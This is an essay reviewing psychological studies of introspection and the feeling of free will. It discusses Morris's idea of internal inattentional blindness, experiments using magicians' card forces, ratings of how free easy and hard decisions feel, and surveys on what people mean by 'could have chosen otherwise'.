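If some people can report their weights or biases and others can't, the processes involved may not be hidden by nature. Adam Morris, who led the studies of homes and movies, develops this idea in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025). The title refers to a famous experiment in which people concentrating on a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Anyone not busy with something else could easily see the gorilla. Morris proposes that people miss some of their own mental processes for the same reason, and calls this internal inattentional blindness.

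For example, someone who is asked how common murder is may try to think of cases and base her answer on how easily they come to mind. She might not notice herself doing this, but perhaps she could if she paid attention. Morris doesn't think attention could reveal everything. The computations that let people see depth are probably out of reach, as are the details of how memory retrieves a particular murder.

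Many practitioners rely on this hypothesis, but few studies have tested it directly. Cognitive therapists teach patients to notice automatic thoughts that affect their moods, and meditation teachers claim to teach something similar. Many of their clients say that it works, but Morris warns that "aggregated anecdotes do not sum to good evidence". He also finds some experimental support. In one line of research, people showed less choice blindness after an interviewer carefully guided them through describing their experience. They may have learned to observe how they chose, but the interview could also have helped them remember which face they had picked.

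The closest thing to a direct test comes from research on implicit attitudes, the automatic likes and dislikes that psychologists infer from tasks such as sorting words and pictures quickly. Their results surprise many people, but when Adam Hahn and colleagues asked participants to pay attention to their automatic reactions, the participants predicted their own results quite accurately.

Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, give a reason to doubt that these people were looking inward. Earlier studies had asked about familiar targets such as racial groups, so participants could have guessed their results from what they knew about their own opinions and the society they grew up in. The researchers therefore created new attitudes in 4,448 participants, using procedures meant to push their implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite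 directions. Participants who could sense their implicit attitudes should still have predicted them correctly. But their predictions were either unrelated to their results or accurate only for those whose two attitudes agreed. They apparently inferred their implicit attitudes from their explicit ones.

This removes much of the best evidence for Morris's hypothesis but does not show that the hypothesis is false. He thinks attending to one's own mind is a skill that takes practice. The relevant events may last only tenths or hundredths of a second, and people have to observe them while carrying on with the task at hand. In the guided interviews, describing a single moment often takes more than half an hour, and beginners repeatedly start theorizing about themselves instead of describing it. People may also avoid attending to what they find if it is unflattering.

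Morris suggests testing the hypothesis with the mere exposure effect. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but they usually deny that familiarity influenced them. Researchers could train some people in meditation, without mentioning familiarity, and see whether they become more likely to report its influence. The effect disappears when all the showings of an item come in a row, so people who notice the influence should stop reporting it in that case. People who have only adopted the theory that familiarity increases liking would probably keep reporting it.

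### From labelled tables to daily decisions

The studies of homes and movies gave people unusually good conditions for knowing how they chose. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, but did not mention that there would be questions about it. If people are usually unaware of their choice process because they don't pay attention to it, this instruction alone may have made them more aware than usual. Participants also reported a general policy after applying it 100 times, while a renter may choose an apartment only once in several years.

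The table also named every attribute that the researchers later asked about. This made the questions relevant and sensitive, as Newell and Shanks recommend, but the studies therefore tested awareness only of factors that people had been reading about for the past hour or so. A real visitor to an apartment might be influenced by things that nobody has listed for her, such as the smell of coffee or having seen a much worse place that morning. The studies also provide little evidence about position effects like the one on the stocking shoppers, because the researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and the homes, never asked about position, and excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side more than 80% of the time.

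Morris and colleagues accept that influences may be harder to notice when nobody spells them out, and that people may not want to know, or to admit, what influences their choices about other people. They add that their task may also have made people *less* aware in some ways, because the choices were trivial and repetitive, and people might watch themselves more closely when choosing a real home.

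The results therefore apply best to decisions in which a person deliberately compares options on features she can name, such as choosing a phone plan or a used car. Cash and Oppenheimer found similar results for choices of jobs, colleges and romantic partners, but their participants also chose between options described by lists of attributes, which few people do when choosing a partner.

For decisions of this kind, we can no longer reasonably assume that people don't know what drives their choices. This is a problem for Spinoza's explanation if such decisions still feel free, as they presumably do. A defender could reply that the renter may still not know why she cares about size. But some participants knew their weights almost perfectly and others hardly at all. If ignorance of one's weights contributes to the feeling of freedom, the participants who hardly knew theirs should have felt freer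 as they chose. Researchers could test this by adding a question to the task about how free participants felt.

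## Covert influence: how free people feel when a choice is steered

Unlike the researchers who studied choices of homes and movies, psychologists who study magic ask people how free they felt, usually just after a magician has steered them towards a particular card. Magicians call these steering techniques "forces". When a force works, the spectator takes the card the magician wanted and believes she could have taken any other.

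Forces are useful for studying this question because the experimenter knows what influenced the choice and can make the influence strong. Unseen primes changed at most about one key press in ten, while one force described below worked on almost everyone. The magician can also ask how free the choice felt without interrupting the show. Pailhès and Kuhn note in *Mind control trick* that most earlier research on free will used simple actions, such as deciding when to press a button, whereas a spectator may have 52 cards to choose from.

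Pailhès, Rensink and Kuhn, in *A Psychologically Based Taxonomy of Magicians’ Forcing Techniques*, distinguish decision forces from outcome forces. A decision force covertly influences which card a person picks, for example by making one card easier to see. An outcome force does not influence what she picks, but ensures that she ends up with the same card whatever she does. After an outcome force, the spectator is right that nobody steered her choice, but she wrongly believes that her choice determined which card she got.

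### A card that stays in view longer

In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?*, Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues (2013) had a professional magician perform for 31 people, one at a time, in a shopping mall. He first flicked through a deck in front of each spectator, showing one card slightly longer than the rest, and asked them to choose a card in their mind. He then held out the deck for them to take a card, and timed his movements so that the card he wanted reached their fingers just as they picked.

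The first force worked on 14 people (45%) and the second on 17 (just under 55%). When a force failed, the magician used sleight of hand to produce the chosen card, so he always seemed to have guessed correctly. After each guess, the spectator rated from 0 to 10 how freely she had chosen. The ratings averaged 8.6 when the force had worked and 8.9 when it had failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings were not significantly higher when people named a card or thought of a number with no force.

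With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real drop of a point or so. The scale is also a problem, because the magician told people to answer 0 if they felt manipulated and 10 if they had decided without any outside influence. A high rating may therefore mean only that someone had not noticed an influence.

In the laboratory, Shalom and colleagues showed 20 people videos of a magician flicking through a deck. Each video showed about 49 cards in four seconds. People chose the card that stayed in view longest 21% of the time and the last card 15% of the time, compared with about 2% for a card picked at random. They also rated how forced each choice felt. The effect of a card's time in view was roughly as follows:

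| Time in view | Effect on choice | Effect on feeling forced |
|---|---|---|
| Under 120 milliseconds | None | None |
| 120 to 200 milliseconds | Chance of choosing the card rises almost tenfold, to about 10% | None |
| Over 200 milliseconds | Chance of choosing the card becomes very high | People feel that the card was forced |

Showing a card for longer, within the range of 120 to 200 milliseconds, made people more likely to choose it without making the choice feel less free. These limits are approximate because they come from the averaged results of 20 people.

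People also differed in how well they could tell when the magician's handling of the deck had influenced them. Shalom and colleagues scored each person by roughly the probability that she would rate a randomly chosen forced choice as more forced than a randomly chosen unforced one. A score of 0.5 means she could not tell them apart, and 1 means she always could. The average was 0.62 for cards that stayed in view longest and 0.61 for cards at the end of the deck. Five people did little better than chance on either. Six could detect only the influence of time in view, two could detect only the influence of position, and seven could detect both to some extent. The researchers describe a "marked blindness" to forcing, but that phrase seems too strong for the laboratory results if 15 of the 20 people could detect at least one influence.

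Olson, Amlani and colleagues (2015), in *Influencing choice without awareness*, used a much stronger version of the same force. Jay Olson, also a professional magician, approached people on university campuses and streets in Vancouver. He flicked through the deck in about half a second, so that the target card was probably the only one they could see clearly. Of the 105 people in the analysis, 103 (98%) chose it. He then asked whether they had felt free to choose any card or felt that he had influenced them. Only about 9% of those who chose the target said they felt influenced, and two of them were just generally suspicious. One said it looked like a magic trick, so he was probably influencing her.

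Olson also asked 61 of the people who had chosen the target why they chose it:

- 32 said they had no reason.
- 11 said it was the only card they had seen clearly.
- 8 said it stood out.
- 10 gave explanations that Olson and colleagues classed as confabulations. Most of these people said the card had a bright colour, and some said so about a black card.

So 19 people gave essentially the right reason. Only ten people in the whole experiment said their choice had not felt free, so at least nine of these 19 must have felt free even though they could say what had led them to the card. They may not have realised that the magician had arranged it.

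A computer version of the trick gave a similar result. Forty-three students watched 28 rapid series of cards. In each series, one card stayed on the screen for 150 milliseconds and the others for 20 to 70. The students chose the longer-lasting card 30% of the time. Few mentioned that one card lasted longest until the experimenters asked, but 60% then said they had noticed. Since 66% said they had a free choice, at least a quarter of the students must have said both. But asking about the longer-lasting card may have led some to say they had noticed it. Students could also have noticed it without realising that it affected their choices.

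### The easiest card to reach

In another force, the magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks the spectator to push one forward. Right-handed people tend to push the third card from their left, the easiest one to reach. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) tried this in two experiments with 100 people each. Overall, 52% chose the third card, about twice the 25% expected if all four cards were equally popular.

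The experimenter asked some people to "push a card" and others to "choose a card" and then push it. In the second experiment, where everyone had to use their right hand, 60% of those told just to push a card took the third one, compared with 36% of those told to choose first. People who took a different card typically said they had thought of taking the third one and then changed their minds. This fits Evans and Stanovich's account, in which analytical thinking changes an intuitive default.

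People who took the third card did not feel significantly less free than people who took another, but this comparison could easily miss a real effect. If position had made no difference, about 25 people in every 100 would have taken the third card, so position influenced only about half of the 52 who did. If being steered lowered a person's freedom rating by 10 points out of 100, the average for everyone who took the third card would fall by only about 5.

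The wording made no difference to how free people felt in the first experiment. In the second, people who heard "choose" felt somewhat freer, averaging 80 on a scale where 100 meant completely unrestricted, compared with 67 for those who heard only "push". They may have felt freer because the cards' positions influenced them less. But "push a card" also sounds more like an order, which could make people feel less free whatever card they take.

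People who felt they had decided more deliberately were less likely to take the third card, but they did not feel noticeably freer. The correlation between felt deliberation and felt freedom was only 0.14. Feeling unrestricted (0.68) and feeling in control (0.53) were much more strongly correlated with feeling free. At least for this small decision, people did not need to feel they had thought it over to feel free.

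### Diamonds drawn in the air

The British illusionist Derren Brown invented a force that uses gestures and speech to make people think of the three of diamonds. The magician says he will transmit a card to the spectator's mind. He traces a diamond shape with his hands as he asks her to imagine a screen, and quickly draws little threes in the air as he asks her to imagine the numbers on the card.

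Pailhès and Kuhn, in *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, tested whether gestures and verbal cues could steer people towards choosing the three of diamonds. Of 90 people who saw the performance live or on video, 16 (18%) chose that card, compared with none of 23 people who watched a video without the cues. Priming studies have often failed to replicate, but in another study by the same researchers, 15% of 240 people chose the three of diamonds.

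The 16 people who chose the target rated their freedom at 83.5 out of 100 on average, and the others averaged 80. Most of the 16 probably would not have named that card without the prompts, so nearly all of them had been steered, which was not true of the people who took the third card in the row. But 16 people are too few to rule out a modest difference in how free the two groups felt.

Most of the 90 participants (72%) noticed at least some of the gestures, but few connected them with their choice. Of the 35 people who chose a three of any suit, seven said they knew why, and only three of those seven mentioned anything related to the gestures. One of the others said she always seemed to count in threes and had chosen diamonds because she hated jewellery.

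### Free choices that change nothing

In the Criss-Cross force, the spectator lifts some cards off the top of the deck and puts them on the table. The magician lays the rest of the deck across them. He then picks up the upper pile and tells her to take "her" card from the top of the lower one. This card was on top of the deck at the start, so she would have received it wherever she cut.

*The apparent action causation* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) compared this with a version in which people actually received the card they had cut to. The two groups, of 30 people each, felt about equally in control of which card they got, and only two people in the forced group realised their cut had made no difference. But ratings of control averaged only 47 out of 100. In later experiments with the same force, people explained their low ratings by saying they had been told which card to take or could not see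 its face. The forced group may therefore have had a weaker illusion of control than the comparison suggests, since even people who really controlled the outcome did not feel very much in control.

The researchers then tried to make the trick easier to spot by numbering the backs of the cards, and they showed some people a simpler version without the crossed piles. Of 60 people, 19 realised that their cut had not mattered. They felt less control over the card than the others, but there was no clear evidence that they felt less free in choosing where to cut. It would be reasonable for them to feel just as free, because they could cut anywhere.

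A force called the Equivoque, or magician's choice, depends on ambiguous instructions. The magician lays out four cards and asks the spectator to touch two. If she touches the card he wants, he keeps that pair and removes the other pair. If she doesn't, he removes the pair she touched. He then asks her to touch one of the remaining two cards, and keeps or removes it, whichever leaves the card he wants.

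Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn, in *The Magician's Choice*, found that nobody worked out the trick in their first two experiments, even though people in the second went through it three times in a row. But their feeling of freedom fell over the three rounds. The researchers suggest that people may have vaguely sensed that something outside their control was happening.

Their third experiment replaced the cards with four holiday destinations, and everyone ended up with Paris. Forty people went through the usual procedure. The other 44 heard at the start that they would get Paris, and then touched destinations anyway. They rated how free they had felt to touch the destinations they wanted, and how much impact their choices had on the result:

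| Average rating out of 100 | Hidden force | Announced force |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 87 | 76 |
| Impact on the result | 62 | 44 |

So people felt less free when they knew the outcome was fixed. They had learned that it made no difference which places they touched, and this may be enough to make a choice feel less free. They had not learned why they touched, say, Bali and Sydney. Their average freedom rating was still 76, perhaps partly because 11 of the 44 forgot the announcement and were surprised to end up with Paris.

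### Hidden and visible causes

If Spinoza is right, people should feel free when they do not know what steered their choice, and in these studies they generally did. But people who had not been successfully steered felt about as free, so the studies detected no additional feeling of freedom from being unaware of one more cause.

A defender of Spinoza could again fairly reply that some causes stayed hidden, since someone who resists the force and picks the seven of clubs probably doesn't know what drew her to that card either. But then the comparison doesn't support Spinoza, because the result would be the same if people simply feel free whenever they notice no obstacle.

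The prediction that people feel less free when they can see what causes their choice has better support. Cards that stayed in view for more than 200 milliseconds felt forced, and people felt less free when they knew they would get Paris. But neither result isolates the effect of knowing a cause. When one card stays in view much longer than the others, the spectator may feel forced because she can hardly make out any alternatives. Shalom and colleagues also asked people directly how forced they felt, so someone who noticed an influence might report it without feeling any less able to choose another card. At least nine people in Olson's street experiment felt free even though they knew what had drawn them to their card.

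The row of four cards would allow a better test. After participants push a card, but before they rate their freedom, the experimenter could tell some of them that the third card is the easiest to reach and that most people take it. Others could hear that the experimenter had arranged the cards to make them take the third one, and the rest could hear nothing. If just learning that the card was easy to reach made people feel less free, that would support Spinoza. If only those who heard about the experimenter's plan felt less free, they would probably be objecting to the manipulation.

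Wincza and Kuhn (2025) found that people felt freer when they selected a card than when they named one, contrary to what magicians believe. This is a little surprising if people feel free because they don't know what caused their choice. Someone who names the queen of hearts usually doesn't know why it came to mind, whereas someone who selects a card may know that it was the nearest. But the two tasks differ in other ways, so the result is only suggestive evidence against that explanation.

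### How far the results apply

People choosing a card, like people pressing keys in the priming experiments, rarely have a preference that the influence would have to overcome. The spectator loses nothing she wanted, so she is right to say she chose freely if she means only that nothing stood in her way. Some participants in the Equivoque experiments said their choices were meaningless because nothing was at stake.

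The holiday destinations were an improvement, since people do have preferences about where to travel. But participants weren't actually going to take the trip, and the researchers had picked four destinations that people liked about equally. None of these experiments tested whether people could be steered away from something they strongly wanted and still feel free.

Magicians also tend to keep the techniques that audiences fail to notice, so their forces are a poor guide to how often people notice ordinary influences, such as a salesperson's flattery. In *What Can Conjuring Tell Us About Cognition?*, Cole and Kuhn (2024), a critic and a defender of the scientific study of magic, still disagree on several issues about its value.

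Finally, people may be reluctant to tell a friendly performer that they felt manipulated. Several of Olson's participants said afterwards that they had felt nervous and pressured. He tried acting more relaxed, dressing more casually and having an assistant ask the questions, but people still usually chose the target and said they had felt free. In the experiments by Shalom and colleagues, choices felt much freer in the live show than in the laboratory, with averages of 8.7 and 5.4 when both are converted to the same 10-point scale. Politeness might explain part of this gap, although the laboratory task was also more repetitive and artificial. Politeness towards a performer in the room should also have raised the live ratings in the study of Brown's gestures, but people who watched a video felt about as free (83 out of 100) as those who watched a live performance (80).

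## Ratings and surveys: which decisions feel free

People choosing a card have little to gain or lose. Psychologists have also studied people's sense of freedom when a decision offers something they want, or when every option is bad. The appeal of the options affects how free people feel more than most of the features of a decision that philosophers connect with free will.

### Good options and easy choices

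*The experience of freedom in decisions* (Lau, Hiemisch and Baumeister, 2015) tested two ideas about what makes people feel free when they decide. The first, mainly from philosophy, is that the feeling depends on the process of choosing, including how many options there are and whether a person's reasons conflict. The second is that people feel free when they expect or get a good outcome.

In their six experiments, how free people felt depended heavily on outcomes. People felt freer choosing between two equally good options than between two equally bad ones, and they felt freer when the decision was easy. More options, complexity, uncertainty, conflicting reasons, effort or the chance to postpone the decision generally made no difference or made people feel less free. Baumeister, Lau and colleagues (2018) sum up the experiments in *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human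 Action* by saying that people felt freest when they got a good outcome with minimal effort.

These results don't fit Spinoza's explanation well. Whether a person is choosing between two equally good options or two equally bad ones, she has no decisive reason for either, and she presumably knows as little about what causes her choice in one case as in the other. If ignorance alone determined how free a choice feels, the two choices should feel equally free.

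Easy choices are a bigger problem. Lau and Hiemisch (2017), in *Functional Freedom*, give the example of choosing between a tasty apple and a rotten one. Someone who takes the tasty apple knows exactly why, and almost anyone would choose it for the same reason. Melamed compared seeing all the causes of one's wants to being carried in an elevator. Choosing the tasty apple comes fairly close to that, yet the experiments suggest it would feel freer than a hard choice with no decisive reason.

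Obstacles also affect how free people feel. In *The effects of constrained autonomy and incentives on the experience of freedom* (2015), people who had signed up for an experiment could do it as planned or switch to a much longer, better-paid version. The researchers removed the original version for some participants, who then had to do the longer one or leave. These participants felt less free. People also felt less free when the tasks were unattractive. The paper reports that the two influences were independent, so an attractive task did not cancel out the effect of losing an option. Research Outreach's *Do we feel free when we make hard decisions?* (2021) also describes this study.

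Removing an option lowered felt freedom here, but the number of options made no difference in the six later experiments. Perhaps people mind losing an option they were counting on more than they value having extra ones.

People can also rate small differences in freedom between similar choices. Filevich, Vanneste and colleagues (2013), in *Brain correlates of subjective freedom of choice*, showed 23 people rows of four numbers, such as 3 1 4 4, and asked them to add a number from 1 to 4 that would make the row look random, then rate how free the choice had been. A row of four 3s seems to rule out another 3, while a more varied row gives less guidance. In pilot tests, the ratings were related to how many different numbers the row contained. The researchers had told participants to rate a choice as less free when the row constrained them, so the ratings may show only that people followed this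 instruction, not that visible influences reduce felt freedom.

### Hard choices feel less free but seem more open

In everyday speech, "free" has pleasant associations. People interviewed by Lau and colleagues about feeling free talked about reaching goals, meeting their needs and not being uncertain. So someone who gives a low rating after choosing between two bad options may mainly be saying that she dislikes them, and she might still be convinced that she could have picked the other one.

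Lau and Hiemisch define the freedom of a decision quite differently from the way people rate it. On their theory it is a weighted sum of how much the person reflects, how far the situation leaves the outcome open, and how capable she is of deciding by her own values:

freedom = *a* × reflection + *b* × openness + *c* × ability

Because the theory adds the parts together, a lot of reflection can make up for having few real options. For example, a man might have to choose between giving the main speech at a conference and going sailing with a friend he has missed for years, who is available only that weekend. Under this theory, his decision can be much freer than the choice between the apples, although it will probably feel less free.

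Lau and colleagues tested whether people notice how open such decisions are. They asked people to choose which of three children's homes should receive a donation, and varied how much the information about the homes conflicted. People felt freest when the information didn't conflict. But they judged decisions with more conflict to be more open, less predictable and more self-determined, meaning that the person had to work out the answer for herself. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the study in the United States and Germany.

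So people can feel less free while judging that more is up to them. The judgments of openness fit Spinoza's explanation better than the ratings of felt freedom do, because conflicting reasons leave the sort of gap Melamed describes, in which the causes a person knows about don't settle what she will do. But people might also just be right that these decisions are harder to predict. It is easier to foresee that someone will refuse a rotten apple than which of three deserving homes she will support, and people can recognize this without any false belief about causes.

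Some philosophers think people exercise free will only in hard decisions. Peter van Inwagen, for example, limits it to conflicts between what a person wants now and her duty or long-term interest, and to choices between values that cannot be compared. According to Honma and colleagues, Eddy Nahmias objects that a person who is confident about what to do can also act freely, because she controls what she does and nothing gets in her way. Nahmias's view is closer to the ratings as an account of when people *feel* free.

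Baumeister and colleagues suggest that ordinary people may misunderstand free choice, since controlling one's own life includes facing uncertainty and resolving conflicting demands. That follows only if their theory of free choice is right. People who use "free" to mean that they got what they wanted without a struggle are not mistaken about their own experience. Another possibility is that hard decisions feel free only to people who feel competent to handle them. Lau proposed to test this in a project described in DFG's *Finding causes for the dissociation of subjective and theoretical freedom in decisions*.

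### Do intuitive decisions feel freer?

The most direct comparison of spontaneous and deliberate choices comes from judgments about other people. In *Responsibility Without Freedom?*, Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019) had 133 people read eight short scenarios in which someone acted either spontaneously or after thinking about the options. The options were either identical or different, and the action either important (signing a job contract) or trivial (taking a note). One group rated from 0 to 100 how free each action was, and another rated how responsible the person was for it.

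Participants rated spontaneous actions as freer than deliberate ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they held people more responsible for deliberate actions, by a little over half a standard deviation. Signing the contract also increased ratings of responsibility, but it didn't affect ratings of freedom. An earlier study by Deutschländer and colleagues (2017) also found that people considered actions freer when they were done without deliberation.

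The difference in freedom ratings is small, and the statistical test of it appears to have counted each participant's answers to several scenarios as separate observations, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The evidence that deliberation affected freedom and responsibility differently is stronger because that analysis didn't have this problem.

Vierkant and colleagues mention that participants may have assumed the spontaneous person had reasons she was unaware of. If so, they judged an action to be freer when the person did not know what moved her, much as one would expect from Spinoza's explanation. Another possibility is that someone who deliberates before signing a contract seems to be under more pressure than someone who signs on a whim. People may also think that a spontaneous act reveals more of who someone is. *Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering*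 cites research in which people thought a dream revealed more about the dreamer than a similar conscious thought. If they see spontaneous choices the same way, they may be crediting the person with source freedom, since the choice seems to come from her.

None of this shows how free people feel when they decide intuitively *themselves*. The evidence on that is indirect:

- Lau and colleagues found that people feel freer when deciding is easy, and that effort does not make them feel freer.
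- When people pushed a playing card forward, how much they felt they had deliberated was almost unrelated to how free they felt.
- *Go with your gut! The beneficial mood effects of intuitive decisions* (2024) followed people in daily life and asked them to report when they were about to make a decision. Its researchers expected intuitive decisions to improve mood more than analytical ones, because they are easier and feel more right. As the title indicates, intuitive decisions did benefit mood, but mood is not the same as felt freedom.

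However, people who look back on their freest actions do associate freedom with thought. ISSEP's *Belief in Free Will* discusses a study by Tyler Stillman and colleagues (2011), who asked people to describe things they had done freely or unfreely. The free actions involved more conscious deliberation, and more often led to good results and achieved the person's goals. These accounts do not necessarily conflict with the ratings. Someone asked for an example of free action may think of leaving a job or moving abroad, which takes a lot of thought, and may remember it more fondly if it went well. She may still have felt unfree while she was making the decision.

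Intuitive decisions probably often feel freer than analytical ones, since they are usually easy. But that could be because of the kinds of decisions people make intuitively. An experimenter could test this by giving everyone the same options and making some people remember a string of digits as they choose, so that they deliberate less. If those people felt freer, deliberating less would be a plausible reason.

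Beliefs may also affect how people experience decisions. Feldman, Baumeister and Wong found in *Free will is about choosing* that people who believed more strongly in free will liked making choices more, found decisions easier and were more satisfied with them. The belief might make choosing easier, or people who find choosing easy might come to believe in free will.

### What people mean by "I could have chosen otherwise"

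A rating of freedom does not show what kind of freedom a person has in mind. Philosophers have mostly tried to identify it by describing their own experience, and their descriptions conflict. John Searle reports a sense that he could be doing something else with "all other conditions remaining the same". Adolf Grünbaum thinks we learn from the feeling only that we could have acted differently if a different motive had prevailed. These descriptions match the incompatibilist and compatibilist readings of leeway freedom, respectively.

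Philosophers disagree about source freedom too. Terry Horgan says that when he moves his arm, he experiences the movement as his own doing, and not as caused by his mental states. Derk Pereboom thinks a person could experience herself as the source of a decision even while experiencing her character and surroundings as determining it.

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, note that philosophers on both sides expect introspection to reveal what the experience is like, even though it has given them different answers. They therefore asked 96 undergraduates who had never studied the philosophy of free will. The students imagined having made a tough decision between two alternatives and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise", and then said which of these they would mean:

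- that they could have chosen differently even if everything at that moment had been exactly the same
- that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as what they wanted or what came to mind
- neither of these

About two thirds chose the second answer, which is compatible with determinism. About a third chose the first, which is not.

This was a pilot study, and it asked about a thought people have after deciding, not how open the options feel beforehand. Some people may also have chosen the second answer for the wrong reason. Someone who took a job for the salary may find it hard to imagine turning it down with exactly the same wishes and information. That means only that she *would* not have turned it down, and she may still believe that she *could* have.

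Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013) asked people about their experience while they were deciding. In one experiment, participants chose which of two charities should get a donation. Some only imagined the choice, while others decided where real money would go. Participants rated how much they agreed that it felt as if they could choose either charity. Those who agreed then read an explanation of determinism, called "causal completeness" in the study. After passing a short test on it, they rated whether they really couldn't have chosen differently if causal completeness is true.

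Agreement averaged 5.60 out of 7 after imagined choices and 5.78 after real ones, so most people thought determinism would make their feeling false. In another experiment, participants chose between two buttons, one of which paid a five-cent bonus. One group mostly agreed that determinism would have removed their ability to choose differently (5.34). Another group, who had agreed that it felt as if they did not know which button paid the bonus, mostly denied that determinism would mean they had known (2.66). Deery and colleagues took this as evidence that the feeling of being able to choose either option is more than a feeling of uncertainty.

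Honma and colleagues point out that the second experiment tested the wrong kind of uncertainty. On the compatibilist reading in question, a person deliberating feels that it is still open which button she will press. Whether she knows what each button pays is a separate question. The shopper in the bookshop may have already read the book and know exactly what is in it, without knowing whether she will buy it.

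Explaining determinism to participants may also have changed what they reported. Horgan thinks people normally apply a modest standard for being able to do otherwise, but raise it without noticing when someone brings up determinism. If so, the answers in these experiments reflect the higher standard rather than how the decision felt at the time.

The most damaging problem is that people may not understand determinism even after passing a test on it. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2023) gave people a description of a deterministic world and a comprehension test. They then gave those who passed statements expressing one of three misunderstandings:

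| Misunderstanding of determinism | Share agreeing with at least one of four statements | Likely effect on people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's beliefs and desires have no effect on what they do | About 95% | Makes determinism seem a greater threat to freedom |
| What happens would have to happen no matter what | About 95% | Makes determinism seem a greater threat to freedom |
| Some events in the deterministic world are not really determined | About two thirds | Makes determinism seem a smaller threat to freedom |

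Agreeing with just one of the four statements was enough to count as confused, so some people may have been counted because they misread a single item. But the confusion was so widespread that an average of 5.6 out of 7 could come largely from people who thought their deliberation would have made no difference in a deterministic world. The students in the 2004 survey were given no explanation of determinism, so they couldn't misunderstand one, but they also had less help in seeing what "exactly the same" would involve.

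People's experiences may differ, and many may be too vague to support either reading. Honma and colleagues compare describing these experiences to describing coffee, which anyone can tell from apple juice but whose flavour most people struggle to describe in detail. The surveys give reasonable evidence that people usually feel able to choose either option, though a minority in the experiments by Deery and colleagues did not report this feeling. It remains uncertain whether people feel they could choose differently with everything up to that moment unchanged, and neither survey asked about source freedom.

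### From noticing no cause to believing there is none

If many people do believe that nothing determines their choices, they need not have experienced this directly. They could have inferred it. Nichols's argument, which the reply to Kissel's objection relied on, has three steps:

1. A person assumes that if her decision had causes sufficient to produce it, she would notice them.
2. She looks inward and notices reasons for her decision, but nothing that makes it inevitable.
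3. She concludes that her decision had no sufficient cause.

The second step is compatible with her knowing a lot about why she chose. Horgan observes that people experience their reasons as inclining them towards an action without forcing them to take it. Kozuch and Nichols contrast this with watching one billiard ball hit another, where the first ball plausibly does seem to make the second one move. A renter might therefore know exactly how much weight she gives to size and still find nothing that forces her to take the larger apartment. This would explain how people could know accurately how they chose and still feel free.

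Horgan suggests that people may mistake not experiencing a choice as determined for experiencing it as undetermined, a distinction Kissel also stressed. Richard Holton grants that people may experience their beliefs, desires and intentions as leaving a choice open. But he thinks they go wrong if they conclude that *nothing* determines it, because the state of their brain or something in their surroundings might determine it.

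How good the inference is depends on how likely a person thinks it is that she would notice a sufficient cause, and on how confident she was beforehand that there was one. Let *d* be the probability that she would notice such a cause if it existed, and *p* the probability she gave to its existence before looking. After looking and finding nothing, she should put the probability at

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

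Suppose she thinks she would notice a sufficient cause 80% of the time. If she began with an open mind (*p* = 0.5), finding nothing should lower her estimate to about 17%. But if she was already 95% sure that every event has a sufficient cause, it should fall only to about 79%. That is why the observer in Kissel's example, who sees no cause when the lights go out, still assumes there was one. To conclude that a choice had no sufficient cause, people need either very strong trust in introspection or some readiness to believe that choices, unlike lights, might lack one.

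### How much people think they would notice

Kozuch and Nichols ran five experiments on how far people trust introspection. In the first, 32 students tended to agree that someone paying close attention could fail to know *why* he was deciding, thinking or feeling something (5.34 out of 7). Their answers averaged near the middle of the scale on whether he could fail to know *that* he was doing so (4.09).

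The other four experiments compared decisions or reasoned responses with other events. In the second, students rated whether they could usually see what led to their decisions and urges. In the third, students learned about two classic studies and were asked whether the people in them would have been aware of what influenced them. One was the study in which memorising "ocean–moon" made people more likely to name Tide. The other was an older study by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, in which people took electric shocks of increasing strength after swallowing a fake pill. Some had been told the pill would cause palpitations and butterflies in the stomach, which are symptoms of being shocked. They accepted far stronger shocks than people who had been told to expect other symptoms, apparently because they blamed the pill for how they felt.

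The questions in the fourth experiment were about people who gave away more money in a game when there was a webcam, or just a drawing of an eye, at the top of their screen. In the fifth, students were told about recordings from a brain area that causes movement. Activity there began half a second before people either flexed a wrist at a moment they chose or drew back from a picture of a spider. Students said whether, in the same situation, they would already have known when this activity began that they were about to move.

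| What people judged | Decision or reasoned response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what leads to it | Decision: 5.47 out of 7 | Urge: 4.69 out of 7 |
| Awareness of an influence | Blaming the pill: 5.23 out of 7 | Word pair: 3.19 out of 7 |
| Awareness of giving more money because of something on the screen | Webcam: 3.91 out of 6 | Drawing of an eye: 2.71 out of 6 |
| Knowing before the brain activity began | Flexing a wrist: 68% said yes | Drawing back: 19% said yes |

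People evidently expect to be more aware of what leads to their decisions than of what leads to their urges, associations and automatic reactions. They especially expect to notice influences that make sense as reasons. For example, a webcam gives someone a reason to be generous, because another person might be watching, but a drawing of an eye does not.

These expectations are sometimes too high. In the original shock study, only 3 of 12 people said they had blamed the pill. But most of the judgments are moderate, and some are correct. People realised, for example, that someone who named Tide would probably not know that a word pair had influenced her, which is what Nisbett and Wilson had found.

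The experiments also have practical limits. Most participants were American students, some of whom may have learned about the unconscious mind in class. In the third experiment, half of the participants failed to explain the study they had just read about, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

The main gap, though, is that people may think they see what led to a decision without thinking they see everything sufficient to produce it. A diner may be sure that she chose the soup because she was cold, but not believe that being cold left her no alternative. Nichols's argument requires the stronger belief, or something close to it. None of the five experiments measured that belief, or whether participants thought their own decisions had sufficient causes. To test the argument, researchers could ask the same people about both and see whether those who trust introspection most are also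 the most likely to deny that their choices are determined.

Kozuch and Nichols suggest why people might overrate their understanding of decisions. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they understand devices such as zippers and toilets until they try to explain them in detail. In a follow-up study, people did not overrate how well they knew procedures such as baking cookies. A zipper has separate, visible parts, and seeing them can feel like understanding how they work together. Thoughts and intentions are similarly easy to pick out when people look inward. People also rarely find out that their explanations of their own choices were incomplete, whereas someone who forgets the sugar will notice when she tastes the cookies.

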